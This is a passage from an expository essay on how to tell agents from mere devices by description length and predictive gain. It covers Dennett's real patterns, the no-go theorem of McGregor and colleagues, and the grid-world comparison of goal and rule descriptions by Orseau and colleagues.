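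We also have to count the interpretation scheme, because with a sufficiently contrived one, someone could read a game of chess into almost any large and busy grid. The game would then come from the scheme rather than the grid. Millhouse has proposed a test to guard against this. According to the Santa Fe Institute's summary, he argues that the more complex an interpretation a pattern requires, the less likely it is to be real.

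Champagne (2013), in *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation*, describes the two ways of predicting the grid as a long and a short route. The long route takes a lot of work, but its conclusions are as secure as the information it starts from. The short route saves time by discarding detail that we can't recover. For example, if we learn only that someone is sitting in a certain room, we can't work out the exact position of their body.

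Dennett conflates the different savings. He defines a real pattern by the number of bits needed to transmit the data, but illustrates the scale of compression with the work needed to predict a move. He is also talking about effort in the paper's last footnote, where he says that physical-stance predictions trump design-stance ones, which trump intentional ones, but that this power usually requires an unbearable amount of computation. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, similarly says that high-level descriptions make possible both "the compression of data and the reduction of information processing", without separating the two.

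Anyone who wants to measure predictive gain has to choose between two measures. We could fix what the observer knows and count the bits of log loss that the intentional description saves. In the chess example, it saved about 2.4 bits a move for an observer who sees only the board, but none for one who has the whole grid and unlimited time. Alternatively, we could fix how accurate the predictions must be and count the computing steps saved. The saving is then enormous even for an observer who has the grid, provided that a good guess is enough.

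### The falling stone

Compression alone doesn't answer the charge that anything can be called an agent, however we count the savings. Suppose we drop a stone from a height of 20 metres and record its height to the nearest centimetre every hundredth of a second for two seconds. The 200 readings take about 11 bits each, or 2,200 bits. We might reproduce them in 100 bits using Newton's laws, the starting height and the strength of gravity. The stone's path is a real pattern by Dennett's test, and a much cleaner one than frame A, yet the stone is not an agent. Champagne quotes the physicist Paul Davies making a similar point about the planets, whose recorded positions we can compress with Newton's laws. A record of the lectern's position compresses even better, because the lectern never moves.

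We could also compress the stone's path by saying that it wants to reach the ground. From this we can predict which way it will go but not how fast. To recover the readings, we would have to add that it wants to gain about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second, which is the law of fall restated as a desire. This description is much shorter than the list of readings but slightly longer than the law alone. Only the second comparison, between the intentional description and the best description that doesn't mention beliefs or desires, bears on agency.

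The thermostat's rule reduced the earlier 100-minute log from 100 bits to about 28. Suppose an intentional description of the same thermostat, in terms of a goal and some beliefs, gives the same predictions but takes 25 bits to state instead of the rule's 20. The log then takes about 33 bits, which is 67 fewer than with a coin toss but 5 more than with the rule.

We can easily overlook the best competing model, even in very small examples. Gładziejewski compares three models of the string 0110111001101110, counting one bit for each symbol in the model and one for each error. "Repeat 01 eight times" takes 2 + 10 = 12 bits, "repeat 01101111 twice" takes 8 + 2 = 10, and copying out the string takes 16, so the second model is the shortest of the three. But "repeat 01101110 twice" reproduces the string exactly and takes only 8 bits. Similarly, the gain we measure from an intentional description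 can shrink whenever somebody thinks of a better alternative. We can't in general rule this out, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

### Patterns that another pattern makes redundant

In their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*, the philosophers James Ladyman and Don Ross define a real pattern partly by comparing it with rivals. According to *Real patterns and indispensability* (Suñé and Martínez, 2019), their definition has two conditions. A real pattern must be projectible, which means we can use it to calculate things we have not yet observed. It must also be non-redundant, which means it carries information about some data that we could not fully reconstruct from a simpler real pattern. A story about what the stone wants seems to fail the second condition, because Newton's laws already give us the stone's whole path.

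Ladyman and Ross measure simplicity by logical depth, the number of steps needed to produce something from its shortest program. They count computing steps, whereas Dennett counts bits in his bar-code example. Suñé and Martínez find this unusual and restate the definition using Kolmogorov complexity. The choice of measure makes no difference to their own examples, which take little computing, but it would matter for the chess player in the Game of Life, whose history can be produced by a comparatively short program in an immense number of steps.

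Suñé and Martínez then show that the restated definition counts plainly redundant patterns as real. They take three random strings of 200 megabytes each, join them into one of 600 and write it out twice, giving 1,200 megabytes of data. An observer who notices only that the first string occurs twice has found a real pattern, since it reduces what remains to be described from about 600 megabytes to about 400. Adding 200 megabytes of fresh noise to that string gives a pattern that is just as informative about the data, though half of it is useless. This padded pattern still counts as real, because the definition excludes a pattern only if a simpler one can reconstruct *all* the data, and nothing shorter than about 600 megabytes can do that.

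Their own definition compares patterns directly. Write K(D | P) for the length of the shortest program that outputs the data D when it has P to work with. A pattern Q is dispensable if there is another pattern P such that

- K(D | P, Q) = K(D | P), so that adding Q to P doesn't shorten the description of the data any further, and
- K(P) < K(Q), so that P is the simpler of the two.

A pattern is real if it carries information about at least one set of data for which it is indispensable. The padded string fails this test because the original string makes it dispensable.

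By this definition, the thermostat's goal is dispensable, at least as a description of the log, because the two rules give the same predictions and are simpler. But if "it does what will get it food" predicts everything about Bennett's versatile animal that a list of fifty reflexes predicts, the list is dispensable because it is longer. The starting grid in the Game of Life doesn't make the chess description dispensable, because the grid is far more complex. Suñé and Martínez use their conditions only to decide whether a pattern is real, but the difference K(D | P) − K(D | P, Q) also measures how many bits Q saves for someone who already has P. If P is the rival description and Q is the intentional one, this is a kind of predictive gain. It doesn't count the bits needed to state Q, and for the chess player it is zero if P is the starting grid together with the rule.

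Suñé and Martínez point out a weakness in every definition of this kind. Anyone can make a random string count as a real pattern by writing it out twice and calling the result a dataset. They reply that the data must come from actual research, but leave open what exactly should qualify.

McAllister (2026), in *Is any pattern nonreal?*, thinks no test of this kind can work. We can describe any data as any pattern we like plus noise, and he sees no principled limit on how much noise a real pattern can have. He also argues that how well a pattern compresses data depends on what else affected the data. Even if a structure in the world produces a pattern, we can arrange the other causes so that a bogus pattern compresses the data better. He concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are, which parallels the charge that on Dennett's account everything is an agent.

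His first argument seems too strong, because there is a natural zero. If we pick a pattern at random and subtract it from frame A, describing the remainder will usually take about as many bits as describing the frame itself, so we save nothing. The second argument is better, because we can't be certain what produced the data just because we can compress it, as frame F showed. A system might also pursue a goal in surroundings so noisy that describing the goal would not help predict what it does.

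## Every behaviour fits some goal, but goals cost bits to state

Premise 2 of the original charge, that we can describe any behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, parallels McAllister's conclusion about patterns. McGregor and colleagues proved a version of this premise that covers every system with inputs and outputs, not only lecterns and light switches.

### A policy and an imagined environment

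They consider a system that performs one of finitely many actions and receives one of finitely many sensor readings at each time step. The observer knows the system's whole policy but not its internal workings.

The observer then imagines an environment that responds to the system's actions with sensor readings. At any tick, the environment may also produce a success signal, which the system can't detect. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy makes at least one success more likely. If the system's policy is optimal for the imagined environment, McGregor and colleagues allow us to treat the system as if it believed it lived there and were trying to succeed. The system's real surroundings don't matter. A moth that circles a lamp might count as a perfectly rational navigator in an imagined world where the only bright light is the moon.

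Every policy is optimal for some environment. The easiest example is "doom", an environment in which success never occurs. Every policy has a success probability of 0 there, so all are optimal, and a cat, a lectern and a roulette wheel all count as doing their best in a hopeless situation. This interpretation is useless for prediction because it would fit any other behaviour equally well.

A stricter condition is that a policy be the *only* optimal one for some environment. An observer who knows that environment can then work out exactly what a system with that policy will do. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that the policies meeting this condition are exactly the deterministic ones, whose actions involve no randomness.

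### One wrong move ends all hope

The proof that every deterministic policy qualifies uses an environment that tests whether a system follows the given policy. At each tick, this environment gives a random sensor reading and produces success with probability 3/4. If the system ever departs from the policy, the environment turns into doom. A system that follows the policy has a 1/64 chance of not succeeding within three ticks, and it is certain to succeed eventually.

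If another policy differs in its first action with probability *q*, the system ends up in doom without having succeeded with probability at least *q*/4, because there is a 1/4 chance that the first tick brings no success. A policy that departs later also risks failure, because every sequence of readings has some chance of occurring. Only the original policy is certain to succeed. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 would work in place of 3/4. If success were certain at the first tick, any later behaviour would meet the goal.

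When we assign a system the trivial goal, we in effect attribute to it the belief that it can succeed only by doing exactly what it does. This goal is much like the lectern's desire to stay where it is.

Random policies don't qualify, because each one is a mixture of other policies. For example, the thermostat that heats with probability 0.99 when the room is cold behaves, at its first cold reading, like a mixture of a policy that heats at that moment and one that doesn't. In any environment, its chance of success is 0.99 times that of the first policy plus 0.01 times that of the second. This average can't be higher than both policies' chances, so at least one of them does at least as well as the thermostat.

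Unique optimality is a poor way to separate agents from other things, because a lectern that always stays put is uniquely optimal for some environment and a mouse that sometimes hesitates at random is not.

The result can change if we compare a system only with others that share its limitations. McGregor and colleagues adapt a puzzle from decision theory about an absent-minded driver, who must leave a motorway at the second of many identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed any. If he always turns, he leaves too early, and if he never turns, he doesn't leave at all. If he turns with probability *p* at each exit, he succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest, at 1/4, when *p* is 1/2. So among drivers with no memory, the only optimal policy is to toss a fair coin at each exit.

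### A no-go theorem, in a sense

McGregor and colleagues show that a system's behaviour needs nothing distinctive except determinism to be uniquely optimal for some environment. This undermines the hope of identifying agents by some distinctive behaviour that comes from being optimal for something. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and see it as a challenge to Orseau and colleagues, who had proposed a statistical test for telling agents from devices.

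The theorem shows that we can't rule out any behaviour by asking whether it fits some goal, but it doesn't show that all goals are equally good explanations. McGregor and colleagues say their work lacks a crucial component, Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. Their framework identifies which beliefs and goals we can consistently attribute to a system, but not which are better or more natural. They doubt that the trivial goal would ever be a fruitful explanation of a real agent, and they suspect that the way to exclude it is to consider the limits on what agents can remember and compute.

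### What a goal costs

Description length offers a more direct reply. McGregor and colleagues don't count bits, but the calculation is short.

If a system always does the same thing in the same situation, a table that gives one action per situation describes its behaviour. With *n* situations and *k* possible actions in each, the table takes *n* × log₂ *k* bits. For example, the experiments in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) used small artificial worlds with 10 states and 4 actions. A table for one of these worlds takes 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million possible policies.

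The trivial goal has to specify, for every situation, which action avoids disaster, so it contains the whole table. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) uses a similar goal, which scores 1 for whatever the system does and 0 for anything else. The paper also states that a goal produces behaviour only when combined with a planner, a procedure that turns goals into actions. For the trivial goal, the planner can just choose the action with the highest score. Describing this planner still takes a few bits, so the trivial goal and its planner together take slightly more bits to state than the table.

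If we can state a goal in *g* bits and the planner in *p* bits, the saving compared with the table is

*n* × log₂ *k* − *g* − *p*.

Suppose a delivery robot works in a town with 65 junctions, each with four roads leading from it, and always ends up at the same depot. A table of which road it takes from each of the other 64 junctions needs 64 × 2 = 128 bits. If we already have a map, we can instead name the depot in about 6 bits and add a planner, "take the road that begins the quickest route". If the planner needs 40 bits, this description saves about 128 − 6 − 40 = 82 bits. The trivial goal, to take exactly the roads listed in the table, still needs 128 bits. If the planner that looks them up needs 10 bits, the total is 138, which is 10 more than the table alone.

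Bennett and Dennett left open how long the list must be, but we can now calculate it for this robot. The goal and planner take 46 bits and each table entry takes 2, so the goal gives the shorter description once there are more than about 23 junctions. The difference is much larger if the robot's destination changes. Tables for ten depots would take 1,280 bits, while ten goals and one planner take only 100.

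Describing the robot by its goal can still save bits if it makes mistakes. Suppose it takes a wrong road at 6 of the 64 junctions. Once we know that there are six, stating which junctions they are takes about 26 bits, and stating which of the three wrong roads it takes at each adds about 10, so the saving falls from 82 bits to 46. If all six mistakes are detours around a single road that the robot wrongly treats as closed, we can name that road instead. The town has 130 roads, so this takes about 7 bits, which brings the saving back up to 75. Attributing a false belief to the robot saves bits here because one belief accounts for all six mistakes.

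Xu and Rivera's measure of goal-directedness is closely related to this calculation. They imagine choosing a goal by giving each possible transition between states a random score, then finding a policy that is optimal for that goal. They divide the probability of getting a particular policy this way by the probability of getting it by choosing every action at random. If we treat the planner as already known, the base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the number of bits we save by assuming that the policy serves some goal. Suppose that in a world with 10 states and 4 actions, one random goal in 1,024 leads to a certain policy. Specifying the policy then takes 10 bits, instead of the 20 needed for the table. If only one goal in four million led to it, specifying it this way would take about 22 bits, so the table would be shorter.

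They also trained simple classifiers on 10,000 such worlds to distinguish policies optimal for random goals from policies chosen at random. The most informative feature was whether the policy chose actions that led straight back to the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed did this less and reached more of the other states. So although any policy can fit some goal, the policies that goals typically produce have recognisable features. This result depends on how we choose the goals, since a different method would make other policies common.

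### A better rival than the table

It is easy to describe a system's behaviour more briefly than a table does, especially in the framework of McGregor and colleagues, where every history of sensor readings counts as a separate situation. With two possible readings, the table must cover more than a million histories in the first 20 ticks. If there are also two possible actions, it takes more than a million bits. The rule "repeat the last reading" is far shorter, but a system that follows it need not be an agent.

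We can often describe a policy briefly by saying where its actions change. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes the number of bits needed to encode a policy from the number needed to encode its boundaries. Suppose all 65 junctions were on one street, with the depot at junction 40. The table would take 64 bits, one for each junction other than the depot. But "go right until you reach junction 40, and go left if you are past it" takes 6 bits for the junction number, plus the bits needed to state a very simple rule. Naming the depot as a goal also takes 6 bits, and the planner is unlikely to take fewer bits than the rule. The goal gives a shorter description only if the town's layout is too irregular for such a rule.

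Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the rival can be any program at all, the trivial goal is always among the simplest, to within a small constant that depends on the programming language. They were studying how a machine might infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and they measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. A goal and a planner together form a program that produces the behaviour, so the shortest program for the behaviour can't be much longer than the shortest combination of a goal and a planner. We can then turn that shortest program into a trivial goal by adding a few instructions.

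This doesn't make the trivial goal a good explanation, but it limits what we can conclude from the calculation for the robot. Describing the robot by its goal saves 82 bits over a table, but no goal can save more than a few bits over the shortest possible program. That program might search the map for the quickest way to the depot, in which case it would contain the goal without labelling it as one. An informative comparison therefore has to exclude some rival descriptions in advance.

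Armstrong and Mindermann also point out that we can reverse both the goal and the planner. A robot that wants to avoid the depot but always chooses the worst action for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants to get there and always chooses the best. The two descriptions are almost equally long and imply the same behaviour in every situation, so we can't choose between them by comparing their lengths or observing the robot. This is a serious problem for someone who wants to help the robot get what it wants, but it matters less for someone who only wants to predict what it will do.

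They further conjecture that any description of a person's goals and biases that we would find reasonable is more complex than the trivial one, because it would have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They acknowledge that their arguments for this conjecture are mostly qualitative. They also assume that the observer already knows the person's entire policy and so can predict everything that person will do. Dennett's observer knows much less. Someone who merely expects a shopper to choose the cheaper of two identical bars of chocolate can save bits without knowing the exact size of any bias.

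### Reading beliefs from internal states

We could also restrict the interpretations by looking inside the system. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether we can consistently interpret the system's internal states as beliefs. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent can't see the true state of its world. It has to infer the state from its sensor readings and choose actions that bring the most reward over time.

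Biehl and Virgo assign to each internal state of a machine a set of probabilities for the hidden states of an imagined world. This interpretation must meet two conditions:

- When the machine receives a reading and changes its internal state, the new probabilities must be those that Bayes' rule gives.
- The machine's output must always be the best action given its current probabilities.

They call a machine together with such an interpretation an agent.

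In their worked example, the machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state is 1 rather than 2. Suppose the number is 0, which represents certainty that the hidden state is 2. The machine performs action 1, after which either hidden state is equally likely. It then receives a reading that has probability 1/5 if the hidden state is now 1 and 3/5 if it is now 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hidden state 1 should be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25, and the machine's equations change its internal state from 0 to 0.25.

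Biehl and Virgo contrast their approach with comparing how well different stances predict. They assume we already know how the machine works, which they admit is a strong assumption, so the interpretation doesn't have to improve our predictions. The beliefs it attributes to the machine don't have to be true either. A machine with a completely wrong model of its surroundings can still update that model correctly and choose the best actions according to it.

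Requiring beliefs to change sensibly does not exclude trivial goals. McGregor and colleagues proved that if a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, it remains optimal as we update that environment by Bayes' rule, provided we also assume at each time step that success has not yet occurred. They need this assumption because the system needs to succeed only once, so its next action matters only if it hasn't already succeeded.

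Biehl and Virgo's conditions are stricter in one way, because they constrain the internal states as well as the behaviour, but any deterministic machine can still meet them. We can imagine a world whose hidden state is always a copy of the machine's state, and which rewards the machine only for the output it actually produces. The machine then always has the right belief and chooses the best action. To exclude this interpretation, we would again have to penalise interpretations for their length, which Biehl and Virgo do not do.

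## Scoring an agent description against a device description

If every behaviour fits both some goal and some rule, an observer needs a way to weigh the goals against the rules. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) made the first direct formal comparison. A device description gives a rule that maps a system's inputs to its outputs, and an agent description gives a goal that the outputs serve. We can describe any system both ways, so Orseau and colleagues ask how probable each description should be for someone who has watched the system behave, rather than which kind of thing the system really is.

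### The stone and the Go program

They start with informal examples. They find it easier to predict a falling stone's path from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, and they consider the thermostat a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

Their example from the other end of the scale is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Its policy network takes in a board position and proposes a move. The network plays well even without searching future moves, so in one sense it only reacts to its input. But a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes a few words.

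This comparison leaves out the planner. If we know only that the network's goal is to win, we can't predict its next move unless we can find good moves ourselves, which a strong player can do fairly well but a beginner can't. A planner that found perfect moves by exhaustive search would need an impossible amount of computing, and it would still mispredict the network whenever the network made a mistake. So the goal is short to state partly because it leaves the observer to work out the moves. In the formal version, Orseau and colleagues chose a world so small that a computer can easily find the best moves.

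### Averaging over rules and over goals

The observer has a record of a system's inputs and actions. On the device side, there is a list of possible rules, each with a weight fixed in advance, and the weights add up to 1. Each rule *d* gives some probability to the recorded actions. The weighted average of these probabilities is

*D* = Σ *w*(*d*) × P(actions | inputs, *d*).

On the agent side, there is a list of possible goals, also with weights that add up to 1. A planner turns each goal *u* into a policy, which likewise gives a probability to the recorded actions. The weighted average is

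*A* = Σ *w*(*u*) × P(actions | inputs, *u*).

Orseau and colleagues call these averages mixtures. They give the two mixtures equal priors of 1/2, so by Bayes' rule

P(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*).

The odds in favour of the agent description are therefore *A* to *D*. If we take logarithms, the log odds are

ln(*A*/*D*) = (−ln *D*) − (−ln *A*),

which is the device mixture's log loss minus the agent mixture's. Each loss, once converted to bits, is also a code length for the actions, given the inputs and the weighted list. The log odds thus tell us how many bits we save by using goals instead of rules.

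This code length includes the bits needed to pick out a particular rule or goal. A mixture's probability is a weighted average, so it is at least the best member's probability multiplied by that member's weight, *w*. The mixture's code length is therefore at most −log₂ *w* bits longer than the best member's. With four equally weighted goals, that is at most 2 bits. The observer fixes the weights before seeing any behaviour, so nobody can make up a goal afterwards to fit the record, as Dennett complained we had done for the lectern.

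With unequal priors, the observer multiplies these odds by the prior odds. Someone who initially gave the agent description one chance in a thousand would be undecided after a record that favoured it by about 1,000 to 1.

### Four balloons in a grid

In the test world, a yellow triangle can move up, down, left or right on a grid with walls. Four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta) stay in fixed places. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves, so the only question is which kind of description fits the resulting path.

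A device in this world has two pieces of information to go on: the type of cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and the last action. That makes 6 × 4 = 24 situations. A table that gives one of four actions for each situation takes 48 bits, and there are about 280 trillion such tables. Orseau and colleagues also let devices act at random to any degree in each situation, and they average over all the possibilities. The average works out to a simple learning rule. If a situation has come up *n* times and the triangle took a certain action in *k* of them, the device mixture predicts that action next time with probability

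(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 4).

In a new situation, every action has a probability of 1/4, so the first move takes 2 bits to encode. If the triangle has turned left all five times it met a certain situation, another left turn has a probability of 6/9 and takes only 0.58 bits. The mixture therefore uses bits only for the situations that arise, rather than for the whole table.

On the agent side, the goals are to reach each of the four balloons. Reaching the balloon scores 1, everything else scores 0, and a later reward is worth less than an earlier one. For each goal, the planner works out which moves are best from every position on the map. The agent makes one of the best moves with probability 1 − ε and one of the others with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues don't choose a value for this error rate but again average over all values from 0 to 1. If *k* of the first *t* moves were among the best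 for some goal, this amounts to giving a probability of

(*k* + 1) / (*t* + 2)

to the next move also being one of the best.

For example, suppose the triangle goes to the magenta balloon by a shortest path of 20 steps. Learning that it makes no mistakes takes ln 21, or about 3.0 nats. Picking out the magenta balloon from the four takes up to 1.4 nats. If two moves are equally good at ten of the steps, predicting which one it makes takes another 6.9 nats. The total is about 11.4 nats. So even a perfect agent is not perfectly predictable, because it can have several good moves to choose from, as Dennett's chess player usually did.

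### What the paths scored

Orseau and colleagues report the losses in nats. The last two columns of the table show the difference between the losses converted to bits and to odds.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | Gap in bits | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 28.1 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 9.9 | 940 to 1 for agent |
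| Slow route to a balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 16.6 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 36.7 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Changing goals, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 | 49.3 | 700 trillion to 1 for agent |
| Changing goals, no switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | 39.9 | 1 trillion to 1 for device |
| Random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 3.6 | 12 to 1 for device |

For wall-following, the paper also prints a gap of 17.24 nats, but the two losses differ by 25.46, and the table uses the losses.

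Circling is the clearest case of a device. If the triangle turns at every step, it meets only four situations, about six times each, and the learning rule gives a loss of about 18 nats, close to the reported figure. The agent mixture, which describes the circling as an attempt to reach a balloon, loses 37.48 nats over the 25 steps. This is worse than using no description at all, since giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would lose only 34.66 nats.

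The straight path is the clearest case of an agent, but the agent description scores only slightly better than the device description. Orseau and colleagues note that the device description is also fairly simple, since the triangle mostly keeps going in the same direction.

#### A poor performer can still be an agent

On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough. Each step in a grid moves it one cell closer to the balloon or one cell farther away, unless it walks into a wall. If it never hit a wall, it took 51 steps toward the balloon and 15 away from it. That is a poor performance for such a simple task, but a forecaster who expects the triangle to head for the balloon about three-quarters of the time still does much better than random guessing, which would lose 91.50 nats. A rule about what the triangle does when it faces an empty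 cell predicts its steps much less well than this forecaster does.

This is a crude version of Stich's soft line on imperfect reasoners, with random slips as the only imperfection. Because the error rate can be anything up to 1, a triangle that steadily moved *away* from the magenta balloon could be described as an agent that wants to reach it and nearly always makes the wrong move. That description could score slightly better than chance, but no more than that, because it doesn't predict which wrong move the triangle will make.

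The odds in favour of the agent description are also about a hundred times higher for the slow route than for the straight one, although the triangle pursued its goal less efficiently. A longer record usually contains more evidence. If the agent description saves a tenth of a bit per step, the odds in its favour are about 2 to 1 after ten steps and 1,000 to 1 after a hundred. The odds measure how confident we should be that goals predict the path better than rules, not how much of an agent the triangle is. We can't use them to rank systems that we have watched for different lengths of time.

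#### Avoiding walls

A triangle that moves along and turns whenever it reaches a wall could be described as wanting to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues say that this behaviour no longer looks like agency once we see that it can be explained as a simple reaction to having a wall in front. The device mixture learns this reaction with a total loss of 20.09 nats.

The agent description's loss of 45.55 nats shows only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon. The list of goals didn't include avoiding walls. "It wants to avoid walls" is short and fits everything the triangle does, but it would probably have scored badly too. From most cells, three or four of the possible moves avoid hitting a wall, so someone who knew only this goal would be almost as uncertain about each move as someone who knew nothing. The reaction rule, by contrast, picks out a single move.

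#### Changing one's mind

In another run, the triangle heads towards one balloon but turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. Baker and colleagues, who had studied how people infer goals from movements, had pointed out that people often switch goals partway. Describing the triangle as an agent with a single, fixed goal explains this path very badly, with a loss of 92.14 nats.

Orseau and colleagues therefore also ran a version in which the agent may change its goal. At step *t*, it does so with probability 1/(*t* + 1). If it never switches, allowing for switches adds at most ln(*t* + 1) to the loss, or 3.7 nats after 40 steps. A switch at step 20 adds about 4.4 nats, including those for picking the new goal. One switch accounts for the path and lowers the loss to 30.30. If someone changed goals every few steps, the switches would soon add more to the loss than the goals could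 remove, so the agent description can accommodate only rare changes of goal.

This version also tracks which goal is most likely as the run goes on. Between steps 3 and 19, the magenta balloon looked unlikely, but the observer could not yet tell which of the others the triangle was heading for. After the triangle turned round, the observer could be certain it was heading for the green balloon only once it had passed the entrance to the middle corridor.

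The path and the device loss of 64.49 nats are the same in both versions, but the odds went from a trillion to one against the agent description to 700 trillion to one in its favour. The odds in the table therefore hold only for the lists of rules and goals that the observer started with.

#### Moving at random

For the random path, the formula gives the device description a probability of 0.92, but this doesn't mean that a reaction rule explains the path. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would lose 138.63 nats over 100 steps, and both mixtures lost slightly more than that. The agent mixture fitted best with an error rate of around 0.6, which hardly counts as pursuing a goal. The device description still gets a high probability because the formula divides all the probability between devices and agents, and the device mixture lost slightly less by allowing for patterns that the path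 didn't have. If chance had been a third option with an equal prior, it would have been about 20 times as probable as the device description.

### How much the observer supplies

The observer in these experiments is given the map and a list of four goals that includes the right one. If the straight path could instead have been heading for any of 200 cells, each with equal weight, the weight on the magenta balloon's cell would be 50 times smaller, and the odds for the agent description could fall from 940 to 1 to about 19 to 1. They might fall less, because other cells in the same direction would also predict much of the path.

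The list of goals also excludes the trivial goal of doing exactly what one does. In the general theory, a utility function can score entire histories, so it could reward the triangle for going in circles. McGregor and colleagues, whose no-go theorem challenges the method, also point out that the method assumes we already have well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. Orseau and colleagues describe versions of the method that include every computable rule and goal and give longer ones less weight, but they didn't run these versions.

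The device class is also small, and it has less information. The planner uses the triangle's position and the whole map, while a device has only the cell ahead and the last action. Some of the 9.9 bits saved on the straight path may therefore come from having the map rather than from having a goal. The device mixture also has to learn "keep going" separately for each direction. A device class with one rule for all four directions would lose fewer than 18.16 nats, and a small improvement would be enough to reverse the result on the straight path. The agent description would probably still do better on the switching path, where it leads by 49 bits.

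Orseau and colleagues say in a footnote that they leave out Dennett's design stance. They present device descriptions as the formal counterpart of the physical stance, but a device description such as "when there is a wall in front, turn" contains no physics. It is closer to how Dennett predicts an alarm clock from the design stance. The omission matters most for AlphaGo. "It plays the move that a strong human player would be likely to choose" is a short description of how the policy network was meant to work, and it may predict the network's moves better than "it wants to win" does. Their example compares the goal only with the list of weights, which is a weak alternative for anyone who knows how engineers train such networks.

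Orseau and colleagues accept that their measure depends on the observer: they call the probability subjective and subtitle their paper *A Relative Definition of Agency*. Later papers argue for this relativity directly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that a finding of goal-directedness indicates only how well a formal model fits a system, and *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that we can measure agency only relative to a frame of reference. Orseau and colleagues also suggested comparing their scores with human judgements of what looks like an agent, but they did not do so.

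### Later comparisons

Most later work has changed one side of the comparison instead of repeating it. Xu and Rivera point out that the 2018 method had been tried only in small grid worlds, and they changed the goals. In one version of their measure, they give random scores to a limited number of transitions between states and almost nothing to the rest. Goals with so few scores are simple to specify, and the trivial goal is unlikely to come up because it needs a score for every state. This removes the need for a hand-picked list of goals. But they compare these goals with policies chosen at random, or with policies that serve goals with scores everywhere, so they never test the goals directly against a reaction rule like the wall-follower's.

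They also worry that a random policy is too easy to beat. They suggest measuring in stages, first from random policies to policies that serve any goal, and then from those to policies that serve simple goals. The ratios multiply, so the savings in bits add.

Some recent grid-world experiments don't compare the agent description with a rival. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model move through a grid towards a goal square and measured how often its moves were optimal. One set of grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Under an agent description like the one from 2018, these moves would count as random slips. A better description would give the model a second, weaker goal,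 or a false belief that the key was useful, and we could check whether this saved more bits in describing the moves than it added to the agent description. Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone can't settle such questions, because a failure may come from a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal, and they also examine the model's internal states.

The closest thing to a new test of rules against goals is *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The paper explores the idea that we often predict people by a script, such as "wait for the green light, then go", without considering what they believe or want. Its method, ROTE, uses a language model to write short Python programs that would explain what someone has done so far, then weights the programs by Bayes' rule. To allow for errors, ROTE gives the action a program predicts a probability of 1 −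 ε and divides ε among the other actions, as in the 2018 method.

One of ROTE's competitors was AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then works out which actions they would lead to. In a grid world where characters could carry coloured blocks, ROTE predicted the next action more accurately than AutoToM, both for characters controlled by ten hand-written programs and for ten people who acted out the same routines. It was also better at predicting which tool a language-model agent would use next while doing chores in a simulated household. As the number of predictions grew, ROTE needed much less computation than AutoToM, because it could reuse a program once it had found one, while AutoToM had to call the language model again at each step.

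These results favour rules less than they seem to. Hand-written programs produced much of the behaviour, which gives an advantage to a method that looks for programs. Some of those programs contained a goal. One made a character find all the green blocks, using a search algorithm to plan the route. ROTE can write such programs too, and a Python program that searches for the shortest way to the nearest green block has a goal and a planner. Orseau and colleagues' devices could not contain a planner, so better predictions from ROTE's programs do not show that devices in their sense predict better.

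The results differed by task. When Jha and colleagues asked 25 people to predict the next moves, ROTE beat them on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The people were much better than ROTE at predicting characters that were moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The researchers also had the language model write strict finite-state machines, which have a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them and are therefore closer to the devices of 2018. These machines worked as well as unrestricted programs in the block world with scripted characters, but significantly worse in the household. Jha and colleagues suggest that inferring goals may work better for tasks like the household ones.

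## Scoring a goal against chance, and the problem of units

If we compare predictions from a goal only with chance, we don't have to decide which rival rules to allow. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a score that makes this comparison, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They base it on Dennett's requirement that ascribing a goal improve our predictions. The score is the log loss of someone who guesses uniformly among the available actions, minus the log loss of someone who predicts from the goal.

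### From a goal to a prediction

We can't predict much from a goal until we assume something about how well the system pursues it. Orseau and colleagues used an error rate, which makes every wrong move equally likely. MEG instead uses the most random policy that achieves a given level of success, on the grounds that anything less random would bring in further assumptions. The calculation has four steps:

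1. Choose a utility function.
2. For each average utility that some policy can reach, find the most random policy that reaches it.
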